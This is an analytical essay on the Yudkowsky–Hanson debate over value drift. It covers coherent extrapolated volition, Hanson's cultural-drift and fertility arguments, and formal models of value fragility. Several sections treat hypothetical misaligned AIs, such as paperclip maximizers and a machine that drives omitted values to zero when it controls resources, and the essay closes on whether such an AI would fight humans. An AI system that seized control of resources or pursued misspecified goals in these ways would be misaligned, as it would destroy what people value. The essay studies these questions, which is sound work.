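One commenter found it hard to believe that a paperclip maximizer could be dull, since it would master space travel, artificial intelligence and the dismantling of planets. A comment under *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a later repost of the essay, suggests an answer: we may find paperclip maximizers interesting, but a paperclip maximizer would fill the universe with paperclips rather than more paperclip maximizers. Its remarkable tools would last only as long as they were useful for that.

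Yudkowsky argues that the cosmopolitan is wrong to think one can let go of human values and still get a wonderful variety of minds. The wish for variety is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximizer doesn't have it. If no one who wants variety influences the future, there is no particular reason for variety to appear.

He also argues that a change counts as an improvement only by some standard. If a town replaces its library with a car park, whether the town has improved depends on what one wants from a town. If its people later come to prefer car parks, that doesn't settle whether the new preference is better than the old one. Yudkowsky thinks the relevant standard for the largest future changes is human metamorals, which he says exist physically in our brains and nowhere else.

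That last claim is too strong, at least if Yudkowsky means that no other species could have anything similar. He allowed that aliens might evolve sympathy and boredom. But his argument requires only that some powerful minds would lack a suitable standard, not that human brains are unique.

People can also be wrong about what their own standards imply. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob may have false beliefs about what fetuses are aware of, he may have missed a good argument, or his religious upbringing may still influence him after he has decided that it shouldn't. So Yudkowsky thinks of Bob's morality as something that unfolds as Bob learns and reflects, rather than a list of his current opinions. He says that he and Hanson seem to disagree about how far to take Bob's word for what his morals are.

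### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, which he wrote almost five years before *Value is Fragile*, shows that he did not plan to freeze the values of the early twenty-first century and impose them on everyone who comes later, although that is a natural complaint about his argument.

In that paper Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would want under better conditions.

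Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to all of humanity. An AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where their extrapolated wishes agree. It would leave options open where people's futures depend on decisions they haven't yet made.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more cautious about doing things than about preventing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. By the time he finished the paper, he had doubts about putting such rules into the first version, because they might make that version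 too hard to change.

One of the aims Yudkowsky lists for CEV is to "encapsulate moral growth". Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and he expects that some common practice of today will eventually seem just as bad as slavery does now. Two candidates he gives are keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. The AI is supposed to work out what would horrify us later and take account of it now.

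Yudkowsky is also clear that a good future would horrify us in some ways. The America of 2000 would shock someone from the America of 1800, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He is therefore unsure whether the programmers should look at the result before they let the AI act. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge with today's opinions might reject a better world because it was shocking.

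CEV itself wouldn't have to last either. In a mailing-list post from around the same time, Yudkowsky wrote that the collective volition might change its own procedure or replace the friendly AI with some other kind of program. The first version would only have to be good enough to determine what people would prefer in its place.

This is a good reply to the charge that he wants to freeze present values, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson's complaint that the builders would still be acting on their own preference. Yudkowsky admitted as much in the paper: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thought some choice of starting point was unavoidable, and that this one was fairer than letting the programmers write down their own principles.

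The proposal also risks losing sympathy, which Yudkowsky's later essay, from 2009, puts among the few things whose loss would remove most of the expected value of the future. CEV would preserve sympathy only if most people, on reflection, would want to be kind. Yudkowsky thought it likely that they would, but said that his reasoning on the point was worthless. He considered a case in which only 20% of people turned out to be kind after extrapolation, and the other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them. He called this a real possibility, but still refused to adjust the procedure to give the answer he liked. He would let the programmers switch the AI off but not steer it.

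Yudkowsky accepts any change in values, however strange, that people would arrive at by learning and reflecting. Unlike Hanson, he doesn't accept a change merely because the new values outcompeted the old ones.

### Hanson's question about luck

When *Value is Fragile* appeared, Hanson commented that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with "this his grand conclusion". He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether such good values became unlikely only in the stage after ours.

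Natural selection is a mindless process, yet it produced creatures that care about love and beauty. One might therefore expect a later process to produce something similar without anyone guiding it.

Yudkowsky referred him to *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*. One speaker in that dialogue is amazed that so cruel a process could have produced mothers, friends and artists. The other explains how each kind of love could have helped our ancestors, and then says that there is no further coincidence to explain, because we judge the result by values that the same process gave us and so naturally approve of it. The dialogue calls the appearance of love a "moral miracle", meaning that it is astonishing by our moral standards but has ordinary causes.

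The locksmith analogy addresses the suggestion that the universe must favour good values, but it doesn't show how often other processes would produce values we would also approve of. That depends on biology and on how people build AIs. If sympathy helps most intelligent social animals to cooperate, for example, then many of them may have it, and producing it needn't have taken much luck.

A commenter in the same thread roughly estimated that an evolved alien species would be highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to have a human kind of boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or was built by careless programmers, the commenter rated pleasure and pain as moderately likely and the other two as unlikely. These ratings weren't based on any calculation, as another commenter complained. But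 they suggest a reasonable position between the two men, in which evolved minds would often share some of what we value and artificial minds would share less.

In his review of the 2025 book, Hanson returned to the question of how rare good states of mind are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare happiness to an alien custom of keeping a prime number of stones in every house. They think most powerful AIs wouldn't choose a future full of happy, free people, just as most aliens wouldn't choose to live by that custom. Hanson replied that joy and happiness seemed likely to be common. He gave no argument, but one could be made. The number of stones in a house does nothing for its owner, whereas pleasure may help a creature learn what to repeat. If learning systems often need something like pleasure, then happiness is less arbitrary than the stones. But a machine might learn from rewards without feeling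 anything, which would be closer to Yudkowsky's universe without experience.

### Nesov's comparison with death

Hanson and Goertzel both wrote that they could accept descendants with different values. In a 2010 reply on the discussion site LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov called their attitude "value deathism".

Nesov compared the acceptance of value drift to a mistake people make about death. They strongly believe that death is almost impossible to avoid, and they also find it undesirable. To escape the discomfort, some decide that there is an afterlife, and others decide that death is a good thing. He argued that a future with different values won't be as good by our values as it could have been, even if no one can prevent the change.

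He also argued that slow drift is easier to excuse than sudden drift because it feels normal. But if both end in the same values, the loss is the same, just as a village can lose the same amount of woodland over sixty years or in a weekend.

One reader objected that what is possible ought to affect what we want. Someone whose greatest wish is to square the circle with ruler and compass, for example, should stop wanting it once he learns that it can't be done. That is sensible advice about how to spend one's time, but people can still value what they can't have. A widow can accept that her husband won't come back and still consider his death a loss.

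Nesov's argument works well against anyone who approves of value drift only because it is inevitable. It works less well against Hanson, who had called the drift less than ideal but thought preventing it would be riskier. It applies better to Hanson's comparison with our ancestors.

Other readers thought Nesov had overlooked changes we should want. One said his own values included a wish for future decisions to be made by those who had seen what the future was like. Another suggested that "our values" should mean our extrapolated volition. Nesov would then oppose only change that reflection doesn't guide, and there might be no real disagreement.

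But one of Nesov's critics refused the compromise. The critic expected humanity's values to change a little every time someone is born or an uploaded human is copied, and wanted them to. The critic compared these values to humanity's musical tastes, a collage made by a changing set of participants, and thought newcomers had as much right to add to it as anyone. Nesov was asking how good the future would be by our values, but the critic denied that the future belonged to us.

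## Hanson's later worry that human culture is changing in harmful ways

In the 2020s Hanson himself began to warn against one kind of value change. *My Culture Posts*, a list on Overcoming Bias, has two entries from 2018, including "On Value Drift". The next is "What If Culture Is Unstable?", from 31 October 2023, and he added more than fifty others over the following sixteen months. He made the case to a wider audience in the essay "Beware Cultural Drift", which the online magazine Quillette published in April 2024.

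Falling birth rates led Hanson to the subject, as he told Ivan, who runs the Substack Nothing Human, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Probably in about 2022, he noticed that in standard models of economic growth, innovation slows to a stop if population declines. He then asked why people were having fewer children, and found about half a dozen cultural trends that all lowered birth rates. For example, parents now expect to give each child a great deal of attention, and people wait until they are older to have children. One such trend might be bad luck, but several at once made him suspect that something had gone wrong with how cultures change.

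### Norms that no one can change alone

A farmer can try a new plough by himself, and his neighbours will copy it if it works, but a new rule of inheritance does nothing unless his relatives and the courts accept it. Hanson's own example is organ transplants. Only Iran has a legal market in kidneys, and people elsewhere can't test whether one would work for them because their laws forbid it and their neighbours think it immoral.

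Hanson concludes that norms shared by a whole culture become more adaptive mainly when cultures with worse norms shrink, disappear or copy more successful ones. He compares this with the evolution of features that members of a species must share to mate. These features can't vary much within a species, and they evolve because some species last and split into new ones while others die out.

He also draws a comparison with business in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, an interview about the Quillette essay. He says that most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones rather than from firms improving. He says managers can fire almost anyone and could make a fortune by repairing a decaying company culture, but they usually fail. The leaders of a civilisation have weaker powers and incentives, so Hanson expects them to do worse.

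The comparison has limits, because people can borrow part of a culture without joining it. Ivan pointed out that the finance departments of two companies may have more in common with each other than with their own engineers. Hanson answered that, for each behaviour, one should find the scale at which people are free to vary it. That is a good answer, but it narrows his argument to norms that people enforce across most of the world, and he has named only some of them.

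### The Price equation

Hanson makes his argument in words, but an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows more exactly what he is worried about. Let zᵢ measure some norm in culture i, and let wᵢ be the number of people who will follow that culture in the next generation for each person who follows it now. A bar marks an average over everyone alive today, and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. Then

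w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ).

In words, the change in the average norm, multiplied by average population growth, is the sum of two terms. The covariance term measures selection between cultures, and it is large when cultures with more of the norm grow faster than those with less. The other term is the average change within cultures, with faster-growing cultures weighted more heavily.

Suppose two valleys have 1,000 people each. The people of North Valley store 30% of their harvest and those of South Valley store 10%, so the average is 20%. After a generation of bad harvests, North Valley has 1,200 people and South Valley has 800. The covariance is

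½(1.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10) − 20 = 2 percentage points.

Meanwhile, people in both valleys have grown careless and store one percentage point less than their parents did, which makes the other term −1. The average still rises from 20% to 21% because selection raises it by more than carelessness lowers it.

Suppose the valleys had already become similar, storing 21% and 19%, and that each extra point of stored grain helps as much as before. The first valley grows to 1,020 and the second shrinks to 980. The covariance falls to 0.02 points while the effect of carelessness is unchanged, so the average drops by 0.98 points.

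So the covariance is the term that shrinks when cultures become alike. It equals β × Var(zᵢ), where β is the extra growth that goes with one more unit of the norm. If the valleys differ by only a tenth as much, selection is a hundredth as strong. The covariance would be zero even if the valleys stayed different, provided no harvest ever failed, because β would then be zero.

The equation is true by definition, whatever z stands for, so it can't show that any actual norm is doing harm. Change within cultures could also be helpful. For instance, the villagers might notice that the granaries were low and start storing more. Hanson also needs to claim that when cultures change their deepest norms from within, the change has little to do with what would help them survive.

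### What has changed since 1700

In *Our Big Oops*, a February 2025 post, Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving. A driver stays on the road if the car is slow, the road is fairly straight, she can see ahead and the steering works. If enough of these conditions get worse, she will crash.

Hanson says that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people around a village. These people lived close to starvation, so if one culture adopted a harmful marriage custom, famine, war or disease would soon let its neighbours take over. Their surroundings changed slowly, since the world took about a thousand years to double in size, and they were also trying not to change.

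Since then, governments have merged the peasants into a few hundred nations, with common languages and schools, and Hanson thinks the world's elites have merged into a single culture. Peace and wealth let failing cultures survive. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so norms go out of date sooner. In the valleys example, railways might bring in cheap grain, which would make storing 30% of the harvest a waste. β would then turn negative, and the valleys would have to reverse a habit that used to save them.

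In the interview with Ivan, Hanson says people also began to change their cultures on purpose around 1900, when modernists began looking for new ways to live and high schools gave young people a culture of their own. Respondents to surveys he has run believed that the young had won at least three quarters of their past conflicts with the old. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suspected that much cultural change comes from ordinary people copying each other, without any activists. Hanson could accept this and keep most of his argument, since a habit can spread from neighbour to neighbour simply because it is pleasant.

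*Fear Change* (January 2025) explains why Hanson worries about values and not about technology. People can test most tools locally, but a norm is tested only when a whole community adopts it and then grows or declines. He accepts that less successful cultures have copied more successful ones and that activists compete for support, but he doubts that the activists who win are usually the ones whose changes would help a culture survive. He admits that evolution may have given us an unnoticed way of choosing good activists.

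One reader of that post thought Hanson was not critical enough of technology. The contraceptive pill, for example, spread through whole populations long before anyone could know its effects over a century, and it then changed what people wanted from marriage and work. If that is right, the fast and supposedly well-tested changes in tools also cause badly tested changes in values.

### What falling birth rates show

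Hanson thinks his theory is most plausible for fertility. He also lists mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation, and overspending on schools and medicine, but it is much harder to say whether these make a culture less likely to last.

The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the world average at about 2.25 births per woman, compared with about five in the 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. South Korea's rate was about 0.75 in 2024. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. The UN expects world population to peak in the 2080s.

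These figures support Hanson's claim that people following today's most widely copied ways of life have too few children to replace themselves. They are weaker evidence about the cause, since contraception, expensive housing, longer schooling and the survival of nearly all children could have lowered birth rates even if norms had stayed the same. Hanson would say that the culture had then failed to adapt to new circumstances, which his theory also predicts. But this makes the theory hard to test, since harmful changes in norms and failures to change them both count in its favour.

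His forecast of what follows is more doubtful. He says that innovation has been roughly proportional to economic activity. If an economy doubles every 20 years, the last 20 years contain half of all its activity so far, so they should produce a large share of all inventions. If it then halved every 20 years, which is much faster than anyone expects, the next three 20-year periods would contain a third, a seventh and a fifteenth of all activity by the end of each period. Each period would therefore add less to what people already knew than the one before.

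In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan calls this the weakest part of the argument. He notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, wrote that his results were "not a forecast". The anthropologist Robert Boyd, a founder of the study of cultural evolution, thinks universities and laboratories have made innovation much less dependent on population size. Hanson replied that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson may be right, but the economics is a model that can be tested against few past cases, because no rich industrial civilisation has yet shrunk for a century. Hanson also grants that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing.

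### Whether the Amish and the Haredim will take over

If most cultures shrink, those that keep growing will eventually replace them. Hanson expects the growing cultures to be small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. He says both groups have been doubling about every twenty years, and that Christians took over the Roman Empire by growing at that rate for three centuries. Doubling every twenty years for that long would turn a thousand believers into about 33 million.

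Hanson puts the Amish at 400,000. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which estimates their numbers every year, had them at about 178,000 in North America in 2000 and about 401,000 in 2024, so both his figure and his rate are about right. To reach 8 billion they would have to multiply by 20,000, which would take

log₂(20,000) × 20 years ≈ 14.3 × 20 years ≈ 286 years.

The Haredim number about 2 million, and at the same rate they would need about 240 years.

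Hanson told Ivan that the Amish would dominate in "another couple centuries", which is a reasonable estimate if the growth rates last. After 200 years there would be about 410 million Amish. If everyone else had 1.5 births per woman, with 30 years to a generation, today's 8 billion would fall to about 850 million over the same period, and the Amish would outnumber them after about 216 years.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought they wouldn't, and called the projection a naive extrapolation that would break down after a few decades. The Amish have already kept up their growth for over a century, which counts against it failing that soon. But they were a tiny minority throughout, with land to buy, outsiders to sell furniture to and hospitals run by others nearby. It is hard to see how 400 million Amish could all live that way. The comparison with Rome is also imperfect, because Christians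 grew largely by converting their neighbours, and the Amish hardly try to convert anyone.

The projection is especially sensitive to how many children leave the community. If every Amish couple raises six children and one leaves, the population doubles about every 19 years. If three leave, it doubles about every 43 years and takes roughly six centuries to reach 8 billion, and if four leave, it stops growing.

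Hanson knows that the Amish have always lost members to more moderate groups. He told Ivan that the temptation to leave will weaken as the civilisation around them declines and has less to offer. However, he also expects the Amish and Haredim, once they dominate, to grow rich, trade widely, form a monoculture and decline in turn. If wealth and contact with outsiders have that effect on 8 billion people, they may well have it on 50 million. His projection is therefore better evidence that some high-fertility group will matter a great deal than that the Amish will.

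### Whether national values are becoming alike

The World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981, gives a partial test of Hanson's claim that cultures have merged. His April 2024 post *World Value Drift* discusses an analysis of the survey that covers 40 questions and 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once.

Countries' values diverged overall. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant of individual choice, while average answers in Asia and Africa changed little. The gap had mostly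 stopped widening by the 2000s, and countries in the same region grew more alike.

Hanson called this "mildly good news" but objected that the new differences had little to do with fertility, that elites everywhere were probably closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. He also thought there was still far too little variety, given how weak selection is.

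More educated people around the world tend to be culturally closer to the United States, which gives some support to Hanson's point about elites. But the survey samples whole populations, so it can't show whether their leaders have merged into one culture. At least most people haven't joined the monoculture yet, and Hanson should be less confident that they will.

South Korea is a good example of his point about fertility. Koreans have not become nearly as liberal about divorce or homosexuality as Swedes or the Dutch, but they have far fewer children. Liberal attitudes to private life therefore can't fully explain low birth rates. If a shared norm is responsible, it is more likely to be one about schooling or careers, and the 40 questions don't measure how much time parents spend on their children's homework.

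### Whether "drift" is the right word

In biology, genetic drift is random change without selection. Cultural change over the last century does not look random, since one country after another has moved towards smaller families and less religion. A commenter on Overcoming Bias therefore preferred to call it multilevel selection, in which people benefit themselves at the expense of the group. On this view the problem is ordinary selfishness, which groups have dealt with before by policing their members or competing harder with other groups.

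Hanson uses the word "drift" more broadly. He told Rutt that some changes, such as behaving differently in a crowd, follow a programme that earlier selection produced, others result from selection itself, and all the rest are drift. In *Our Big Oops* he adds that drift can be predictable, because people slip back into natural tendencies such as laziness when selection relaxes. He suspects that the return to forager attitudes, which he had already described in *The Age of Em*, is leading people to travel more and have fewer children.

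This answers the objection, but it complicates the theory. If people are returning to forager habits, their values have an endpoint, and the random walk of "On Value Drift" is the wrong model for much of the change. By May 2024, Hanson thought the title of *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* might be a better name for the problem than "drift" (Hanson, 2024).

### Whether people have good reasons for the new norms

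Another commenter on Overcoming Bias saw most of the change as a shift from irrational norms to rational ones, partly because societies no longer need the irrational ones to succeed. On this view, a couple who have one child because they want time for work and friends have made a sensible decision that can be explained without a theory of broken evolution.

Hanson replies in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that changes in norms are mostly not driven by reason. His explanation of fertility shows how this can be true even if each couple chooses sensibly. Suppose a couple would like three children, but all their friends drive their children to violin lessons and would think the couple neglectful for not doing the same. They can afford to raise only one child that way, so they have one. Their choice is reasonable given the norm, but no one decided that following the norm was worth having two fewer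 children.

If the violin norm is to blame, many couples should say they want more children than they have but are held back by other people's standards. If most couples have as many children as they want, Hanson could still call the outcome maladaptive, but he would be objecting to what people want.

In a later post, "You Are Not Your Values", Hanson asks people to be less committed to their values. Some readers responded with other explanations for low birth rates. One blamed inequality, because anxious parents put everything into keeping one or two children in the middle class. Others pointed out that pushing women out of careers would probably raise birth rates but that most people would reject doing so, which suggests that a norm can be worth having even if it lowers fertility.

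### Caplan's view that Western culture wins because people like it

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason and a close friend, is much more optimistic. In a post for Econlib (2014), he compares Western civilisation to a hardy weed that spreads peacefully, even where hostile governments fight it, because it tempts people in many ways. In *The Non-Conservation of Identity* (2018), he adds that villagers who give up their traditions for Western ones may be following reason. He argues that rich cultures tend to be better, because accurate beliefs and wise attitudes produce wealth. He allows for exceptions such as the ancient Greeks, who achieved a great deal though they were few and poor.

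In his 2026 book, *You Have No Right to Your Culture*, he argues that no one is entitled to keep a culture as it is, because culture consists of other people and their choices, such as whom they marry. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2026) reprints the passage. In an article on FEE's site, he asks whether we can trust cultural competition to give good results. He calls the question complicated but thinks the last century went very well overall.

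In *Hanson-Caplan*, Caplan introduced a recorded conversation with Hanson about their disagreement. A reader commented that if Western culture is winning because it is better, religious groups with high fertility can't be about to replace it. But both could be true, since Western culture may attract converts because life in it is pleasant and still shrink because they have few children.

A city where women have 1.5 births each has to draw about 29% of each new generation from outside to stay the same size. It can do this for centuries if the countryside has children to spare, as European cities did when disease killed many of their residents. Ivan suggested that our civilisation might survive the same way, by drawing recruits from the Amish and Haredim indefinitely. Hanson answered that the civilisation has to stay large and attractive to keep drawing them, and that once it has shrunk too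 far, people who leave the Amish will no longer find a high-tech civilisation to join.

Hanson counts copying as selection, so Caplan's converts are evidence that cultures still compete. But in *Our Big Oops* he says that people copy the world's elites, and that the signs they use to recognise an elite may be going wrong. If prestige depends on degrees and late marriage, people will copy both whether or not they help a culture last. Caplan's case is stronger on whether the spread of Western culture has been good for the people who adopted it, and Hanson's is stronger on whether that culture can continue once nearly everyone has adopted it.

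### Why anyone should care whether a culture is adaptive

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view it is a problem if the Amish replace us. If they do so because their norms work better, selection seems to be doing what Hanson wants. He urged his audience to look at culture from outside, but the losses he listed, such as less innovation and less liberality, matter mainly to people inside our culture. If he means only that liberal culture is good and will die out, he could say that without a theory of evolution.

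In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson gives the practical answer that "maladaptive lineages go away". People who hope to achieve something through their descendants need to have descendants. Someone who cares about open inquiry, as Hanson does, should want it to be part of a culture that lasts. He told Ivan that people should pick the few things they care about most and "package them with something adaptive". On this reading, adaptiveness is only a means, but a necessary one for anyone with hopes for the distant future.

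If Hanson's evolutionary theory is right, the process that lowered fertility will keep producing other kinds of problems. A government could try to raise fertility with larger child benefits, but fixing that one problem wouldn't be enough.

People without such hopes have less reason to listen. Ivan's first reaction was that a slow decline followed by an Amish recovery didn't sound so bad compared with extinction. He also recalled that Joseph Henrich, a leading Harvard scholar of cultural evolution, had replied to Hanson that civilisations always collapse. Hanson admitted that he didn't know what to say to people who don't care what happens in several centuries.

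In "You Are Not Your Values", Hanson goes further, reminding readers that they existed before they took on their present values and saying that the cultural processes behind those values are badly broken. Several readers replied that one can criticise a value only by appealing to another, so someone who gives up a value because it is maladaptive must already care about being adaptive. One reader granted that evolution had given him aims that differ from what it selects for, and said he did not want to be corrected.

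The readers' objection seems right but incomplete, because most people do care about some things that depend on survival. A woman who loves her language may give up her dislike of large families if she learns that the language will otherwise die with her grandchildren. She is using one of her values to revise another, which is roughly what Yudkowsky means by metamorals.

The claim about broken processes is harder to defend. It suggests that values are trustworthy if they have survived selection. But societies with both slavery and the subjection of women survived selection for thousands of years.

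### Whether Hanson contradicts himself

In 2010 Hanson found it acceptable, if not ideal, that later generations would depart from our values. Ivan asked him why someone who welcomes AI descendants should be so upset by cultural drift. Hanson answered that his priority is for something to continue on from us. If it does, he thinks it makes sense to try to influence which of our features survive, but not to try to stop change altogether.

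This reconciles his views fairly well. Hanson never accepted every change of values, since he expected competition to keep descendants adaptive, and he now thinks that competition among cultures has largely stopped. He still accepts change that a lineage survives, but objects to change that ends it. Maladaptive values, unlike merely strange ones, disappear along with the people who hold them, so accepting them doesn't make way for a new kind of descendant. A father may be content for his son to become a monk or a soldier and still object if the son starts drinking himself to death.

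It also removes some of the difficulty with the random walk in "On Value Drift". Values can drift freely when selection is weak and follow circumstances closely when it is strong, so Hanson's two accounts of history would describe different periods.

But the reconciliation doesn't cover the future Hanson predicts. He told Ivan that extinction is not the main risk, and that someone will get away in the lifeboats. The Amish are human, and in his broad use of the word they would be our descendants at least as much as any AI would. If they fill the world, the human lineage will have survived and selection will have worked. But a particular culture would die out, along with its democracy, gender equality and open inquiry. Hanson minds because he values these things and expects the Amish to discard them.

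That is a good reason, but it is close to Yudkowsky's reason for minding what AIs will want. Hanson could say that he is comparing likely futures and prefers the one with more inquiry and growth. He would then have to compare AI futures in the same way, which he accepts, since he told Ivan that people should push for the AI future they like best. But he can no longer answer someone who fears for human values by pointing out that our ancestors lost theirs too, because he now uses the Romans' loss of their values to the Christians as a warning.

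He could instead use survival as his only standard and give up his complaint about the Amish. But by that standard, the people who care only about the height of their towers would also be acceptable, provided they had enough children. Hanson doesn't seem to want that either. His advice to package what we love with something adaptive makes sense only if some adaptive futures are much better than others, and he has to use the values we have now to say which ones.

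## How much is lost when values are only partly inherited

Suppose our descendants share most of our values, but not all of them. Yudkowsky thinks a single missing value could leave their future almost worthless. Hanson has called departures from our values acceptable, if not ideal. Neither offers a calculation, but a simple model shows what each has to assume.

### A precise version of the claim

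In his 2024 essay "An Even Deeper Atheism", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that readers of Yudkowsky easily come away with the lesson that optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong values tends to lead somewhere worthless or horrible. More exactly, suppose two agents, A and B, differ slightly in their values on reflection, meaning the values they would hold after thinking everything through and removing the contradictions. Value is fragile if a future that A optimizes very hard will generally be poor by B's values.

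For example, one philosopher wants the greatest total happiness and another wants the highest average happiness. Today they agree about nearly everything and give to the same malaria charity. If the first controlled a galaxy, she might fill it with as many people as it could feed, each with a life barely worth living. The second would find that future dismal and would prefer a few million extremely happy people.

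The definition doesn't settle how much people would still disagree after reflecting. Perhaps nearly everyone would arrive at the same values, in which case fragility would rarely matter between humans. Or perhaps people would always differ a little but would be delighted with each other's ideal worlds. One person has reason to fear another's ideal future only if their values still differ after reflection and value is fragile to that difference.

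### Why a good guide can fail at the extreme

The usual argument for fragility is called extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them as targets. In the extremal version, they break down because someone searches far outside the range where they held.

A gardener notices that her taller tomato seedlings are usually healthier. If she picks the tallest of the twenty on her windowsill, she will probably get a good plant. If she tries thousands of growing conditions and picks the tallest seedling, she may well get one that grew in a dark cupboard, because seedlings grow upwards faster without light. It will be pale and thin and will soon fall over.

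Carlsmith sketches the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he knows of. Among familiar options, those that score well on slightly wrong values mostly score well on the right ones too. But a very powerful agent searches a much larger space of options, where the two scores are no longer correlated. We should therefore expect the future that scores highest on the wrong values to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

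The argument is weak where it assumes that the connection disappears completely instead of loosening. The seedling from the cupboard is a bad tomato plant, but it is still a tomato plant, and much closer to what the gardener wanted than a random heap of atoms. Carlsmith himself says the argument needs a better account of when and why the connection fails.

Hanson does find some support in ethics for the idea that value is fragile. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end up far apart. Utilitarians and religious believers agree about theft and charity. But Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality recommends singing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

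The further an AI's values are from ours, the less it has to optimize before the outcome is bad for us. Even a paperclip maximizer that optimized weakly would produce very little that people want. But an AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave just like an honest one in ordinary work, and the difference would show only if it searched through very unusual options. The argument that value is fragile is therefore weaker for AIs that resemble us, unless they also optimize their values to the extreme.

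### Five goods and one budget

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more exact result in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (2020). They imagine a person who cares about several features of the world, and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, and the features compete for limited resources. The machine keeps making small changes that raise its score. If it settles on some state, every feature left out of its goal will be at its lowest possible level, because any resources used for that feature could have gone to one the goal includes.

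They also worked out when this leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, the neglected features must be able to get worse without limit, and gains in the others must be too small to compensate. If a feature can't fall below some floor, the damage may be modest, depending on how the person's values combine.

Suppose people value friendship, knowledge, beauty, comfort and freedom equally, and have a budget of 1 to divide among them. If each extra unit of a good matters less than the last, they do best by spending 0.2 on each. If an AI that ignores freedom takes over the budget, it spends 0.25 on each of the other four.

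If value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, it falls from

5 × √0.2 ≈ 2.24 to 4 × √0.25 + √0 = 2.00,

a loss of 11%. If value is the product of the amounts, it falls from

0.2⁵ = 0.00032 to 0.25⁴ × 0 = 0,

and everything is lost.

The first formula, which adds square roots, lets plenty of friendship make up for having no freedom, but the second, which multiplies, doesn't. Adding can also rule out such compensation if one adds logarithms instead of square roots, because the total then falls to minus infinity as soon as one good is missing. So people who disagree about fragility should ask, for each good, whether a large amount of everything else could compensate for its complete absence. Most people would say that nothing could make up for a lack of consciousness, but many would say that other goods could make up for a lack of humour. Yudkowsky's claim requires at least one good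 whose absence nothing else could make up for and that the minds in power are likely to lack.

The loss also depends on who controls the budget. Suppose a woman who values all five goods keeps half of it and spends 0.1 on each, regardless of what the AI does. Freedom gets 0.1 and every other good gets 0.225. The loss is about 1% if value is the sum and 20% if it is the product.

She could do better by noticing that the AI already provides the other four goods and putting more of her own money into freedom. The table shows what happens if she owns only a small share and spends all of it on freedom.

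| Her share of the budget | Loss if value is the sum | Loss if value is the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 100% |
| 1% | 7% | 88% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 20% | None | None |

She restores the ideal completely with a fifth of the budget, even when losing freedom would otherwise have destroyed all the value. This suggests that the dispute is as much about how concentrated power will be as about how values combine. Someone who expects an AI to take over everything within weeks has to get its values right in every essential respect, while someone who expects power to stay divided can tolerate large gaps in the values of most of those who hold it.

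The same model shows when having many AIs helps. Suppose five AIs have 0.2 each, and each ignores a different good. Each AI spends 0.05 on each of the four goods it values, so every good gets 0.2 in total, and nothing is lost even though none of the five has the right values. But if all five ignore freedom, dividing power among them makes no difference. AIs trained by similar methods on similar data may well have similar gaps. Carlsmith imagines a world where staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers fight and trade with each other. He says it might be better than a world full of paperclips, but perhaps not by much.

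The model makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the woman can keep her share, even though the AI could use it for something else. The second is that people can buy the goods separately and add them up, like coal and wheat. But freedom is only good for the people who have it. If the AI runs four fifths of the world, the extra freedom in her fifth does nothing for the people in the rest. If a life without freedom is worth nothing, four fifths of the value is then lost, which is still better than losing all of it.

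### Fragility from the AI's side

If a human finds an AI's ideal future worthless, the AI will probably find the human's worthless too. A paperclip maximizer would see no value in concerts, just as we see none in a galaxy of paperclips. This affects how likely the AI is to fight humans.

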